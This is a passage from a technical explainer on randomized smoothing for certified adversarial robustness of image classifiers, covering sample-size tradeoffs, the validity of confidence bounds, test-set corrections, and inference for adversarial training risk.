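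The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with $p_A$, whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size $d$ moves the noisy copies towards that boundary and lowers the probability from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d<R$. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original classifier may still be easy to fool.

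Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it for each image:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. Compute a one-sided 99.9% Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the probability of that class.
4. If the bound is above 50%, put it into the formula and return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

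The chance that the procedure returns a false guarantee is at most 0.1%. If the first 100 copies yield the wrong class, the lower bound will rarely exceed 50%, so the procedure will normally abstain. Abstaining does not show that an image is vulnerable. The separate draws in the first two steps prevent the selection bias described above. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to image-matching systems, uses the same two-stage procedure.

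The next table shows the effect of the number of copies when $\sigma=0.5$.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound if 99% agree | Radius if 99% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.1% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 98.9% | 1.15 | 1.91 |

The last column gives the largest possible radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.001^{1/n})$, because the lower bound is only $0.001^{1/n}$ even if every copy agrees. This limit grows very slowly with $n$, and a radius of $4\sigma$ would take about 218,000 unanimous copies. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, show the effect of the limit. With $\sigma=0.5$, they certified 29% of images as correct and robust at a radius of 1.5, but none at 2.0.

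The smoothed classifier's vote is an estimate from a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the two leading classes have vote counts that are too close. With $\sigma=0.25$, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images using 100 copies and on 1% using 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the guaranteed radius can make it abstain much more often by bringing the leading class's share of the vote close to 50%.

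### How many copies are needed

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, argue that far fewer copies are enough for most purposes. They use the central limit theorem to approximate the average Clopper–Pearson bound as

$$p_A-z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}},$$

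where $z_\alpha$ is 3.09 for 99.9% confidence. If $p_A$ is above 80% for all images, the average radius is then about $1-1.64\,z_\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ times what unlimited copies would give. That is 98% for 100,000 copies, 84% for 1,000 and 49% for 100. By this estimate, a hundredfold cut from 100,000 copies to 1,000 costs about 15% of the average radius.

Seferis and colleagues checked the formula on Cohen and colleagues' published models. Using 1,000 copies instead of 10,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and by 18% to 30% on ImageNet. The formula predicts a reduction of about 11% at every noise level. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) later refined these scaling rules.

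An average also doesn't show the maximum possible radius. With 1,000 copies and $\sigma=0.5$, no image can get a radius above 1.23, so the share of ImageNet images certified at 1.5 would fall from 29% to zero. Using fewer copies therefore suits claims about small radii.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes another way to use fewer copies, which is to stop early. Ten copies may be enough to show that an image cannot be certified, so the other 99,990 would be unnecessary. But a tester who computes a new 99.9% bound after every batch, and stops at the first good result, has more than a 0.1% chance of error. A confidence sequence solves this by making all the intervals correct simultaneously with 99.9% probability. One version updates the interval only when the number of copies reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on,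 and allows an error probability of $0.001/[k(k+1)]$ at the $k$th update. These probabilities add up to at most 0.1%, however long the test runs.

Voráček also shortens the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is wider than necessary because counts are whole numbers. With 100 copies, the 99.9% lower bound can never exceed 93.3%, so it is always correct when $p_A$ is higher. Adding a random number to the calculation brings the coverage to exactly 99.9% and increases the certified radius, but two people with the same counts can then get different radii.

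More recent work often uses 10,000 copies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does, at 99.9% confidence on 500 ImageNet images. It also bounds the probability of the runner-up class, instead of assuming that all the remaining probability belongs to one class. This can give a larger radius, but the runner-up is unknown in advance, so the bounds have to hold for all classes simultaneously. A Bonferroni correction would divide the error rate by the number of classes, 1,000 for ImageNet, whereas the paper's method typically corrects for only three to five.

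### When the bound is only approximate

Seferis and colleagues use the normal approximation to predict the radius but base their certificates on the Clopper–Pearson bound. They use the same draws to pick the class and bound its probability, which at most doubles the chance of a false guarantee, to 0.2%. This limit holds because a false guarantee for the wrong class requires a clear majority of the copies, and at most two classes can have a probability as high as one half.

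Using a normal bound in the certificate itself would do much more damage. Suppose $p_A$ is 99.9% and the tester uses 1,000 copies. In 37% of runs, all the copies agree, so the normal interval has zero width at 100% and the formula returns an infinite radius, although the true one is about $3.09\sigma$. The error rate is therefore 37% instead of the nominal 0.1%. When $p_A$ is 99%, the error rate is 1.0%, still ten times the nominal one. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, also warns that approximate intervals can overstate robustness in small samples or at extreme probabilities.

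The theorem about the radius remains true in all these cases, but it requires a valid lower bound for $p_A$. With an approximate bound, the statement "no change smaller than $R$ can alter the prediction" has the stated confidence only in the limit of many copies. The approximation is worst for images on which nearly all copies agree, which are also the images with the largest radii.

### One input and a whole test set

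The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately. If the procedure runs on 500 images, the expected number of false guarantees is up to 0.5, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 39%. A tester who wants 99.9% confidence that all 500 guarantees are correct can divide the error rate by 500. With 100,000 copies, this reduces the radius only slightly, from 1.145 to 1.136 for 99% agreement and $\sigma=0.5$.

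Certified accuracy, the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and robustly at a given radius, needs a different correction. Let $Y$ be the number of images that pass the procedure, out of $n$, and let $\alpha$ be the error rate for each image. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\rho$, the true certified accuracy on these images is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{Y}{n}-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\log(1/\rho)}{n}}-\frac{\log(1/\rho)}{3n}\right).$$

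Their best ImageNet result at a radius of 0.5 was 49% on 500 images. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\rho=0.05$, the formula gives a lower limit of 48.4%.

That limit accounts for the random noise but not for the choice of images. The Wilson interval for the pass rate on all similar images, based on 245 passes out of 500, is 44.6% to 53.4%. The choice of images therefore causes far more uncertainty than the noise, even though sampling the noise takes nearly all of the computation. With a fixed budget, a tester who mainly wants the certified accuracy at a small radius would do better with more images and fewer noisy copies of each.

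Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the computation by giving up the guarantee for each input. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict $p_A$ from the clean image in one pass, then subtracts a safety margin chosen by comparing the predictions with Clopper–Pearson bounds on a separate calibration set. Its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and after about 100,000 images it had saved as much computation as the training used. The confidence level applies to an image drawn at random from the population, so if 5% of the radii are too large, the errors could all occur in one class of images.

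Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, limit how often a robustness test approves an input whose prediction an attacker has changed. With a limit of 5% on ImageNet and a radius of 0.14, their test certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. It used 51 model runs per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 served only to choose the label. Because the limit is a share of all inputs, up to 9% of the approved ones could be wrong if the test approves 56%. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate for a particular set can be higher.

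### Why training data need a different theory

Every interval so far assumes that the classifier was fixed before the tester drew the inputs. Adversarial training breaks this assumption if the researcher measures robustness on the training set. In adversarial training, the researcher looks for the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training examples after an attacker has changed each one, so the chosen classifier depends on all of them. This is selection again, but now from an enormous number of classifiers and for the lowest error rate.

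Let $\hat{R}_n$ be the adversarial training risk, meaning the lowest error under attack that any classifier can achieve on $n$ training examples, and let $R$ be the same minimum for the whole population. Then $\mathrm{E}[\hat{R}_n]\le R$, because the best classifier for the population is only one of the candidates on each training set. The gap can be large. If no two training examples from different classes are close enough for the attacker to make them indistinguishable, then $\hat{R}_n=0$, even if the classes overlap in the population.

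Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove two central limit theorems for this risk. In the first,

$$\sqrt{n}\,\bigl(\hat{R}_n-\mathrm{E}[\hat{R}_n]\bigr)\to N\bigl(0,\mathrm{Var}(g)\bigr).$$

The function $g$, called the optimal potential, assigns each labelled example a value between 0 and 1, and $R$ is one minus the population average of $g$. The theorem is centred on the *average training risk*, so a normal interval based on it would show how much the training risk varies between training sets, but could miss the population risk because of the bias.

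The second theorem is centred on the risk of a population whose inputs have random noise added. It shows that when noise is also added to the sample inputs, the difference between the sample risk and this population risk is approximately normal. The noise makes the mathematics tractable and, unlike the noise in randomized smoothing, does not create a voting classifier. An interval from this theorem covers the risk for noisy inputs, which can differ from the risk for the original inputs.

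Both theorems need strong assumptions. The penalty on the attacker must rise smoothly and ever more steeply with the size of the change, which excludes the usual rule that allows any change up to a fixed limit. Kim and Kwon show why with three equally common classes, each concentrated at a single point. If the attacker can only just move all three points to the same place, the classifier has to guess among three classes, and the risk is 2/3. Moving one point any farther away puts it out of reach and cuts the risk to 1/3. Because the risk can jump like this, it has no general normal approximation.

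The optimal potential must also be unique, because the formula can give several variances if there is more than one, just as the maximum has no single tangent plane when attacks tie. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for most two-class problems in which the inputs have continuous distributions on connected regions, but they have to assume it for more than two classes. The second theorem also requires sufficiently smooth noise and limits on how often extreme inputs occur.

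Finally, the theorems allow every possible classifier and count only right and wrong answers. Kim and Kwon do not cover neural networks or the loss functions used to train them, which they leave to future work. For a trained network, the practical solution is to measure robust accuracy on new inputs, because the classifier is then fixed and the ordinary intervals apply. The calibration sets of Zargarbashi and colleagues must be separate from the training data for the same reason.
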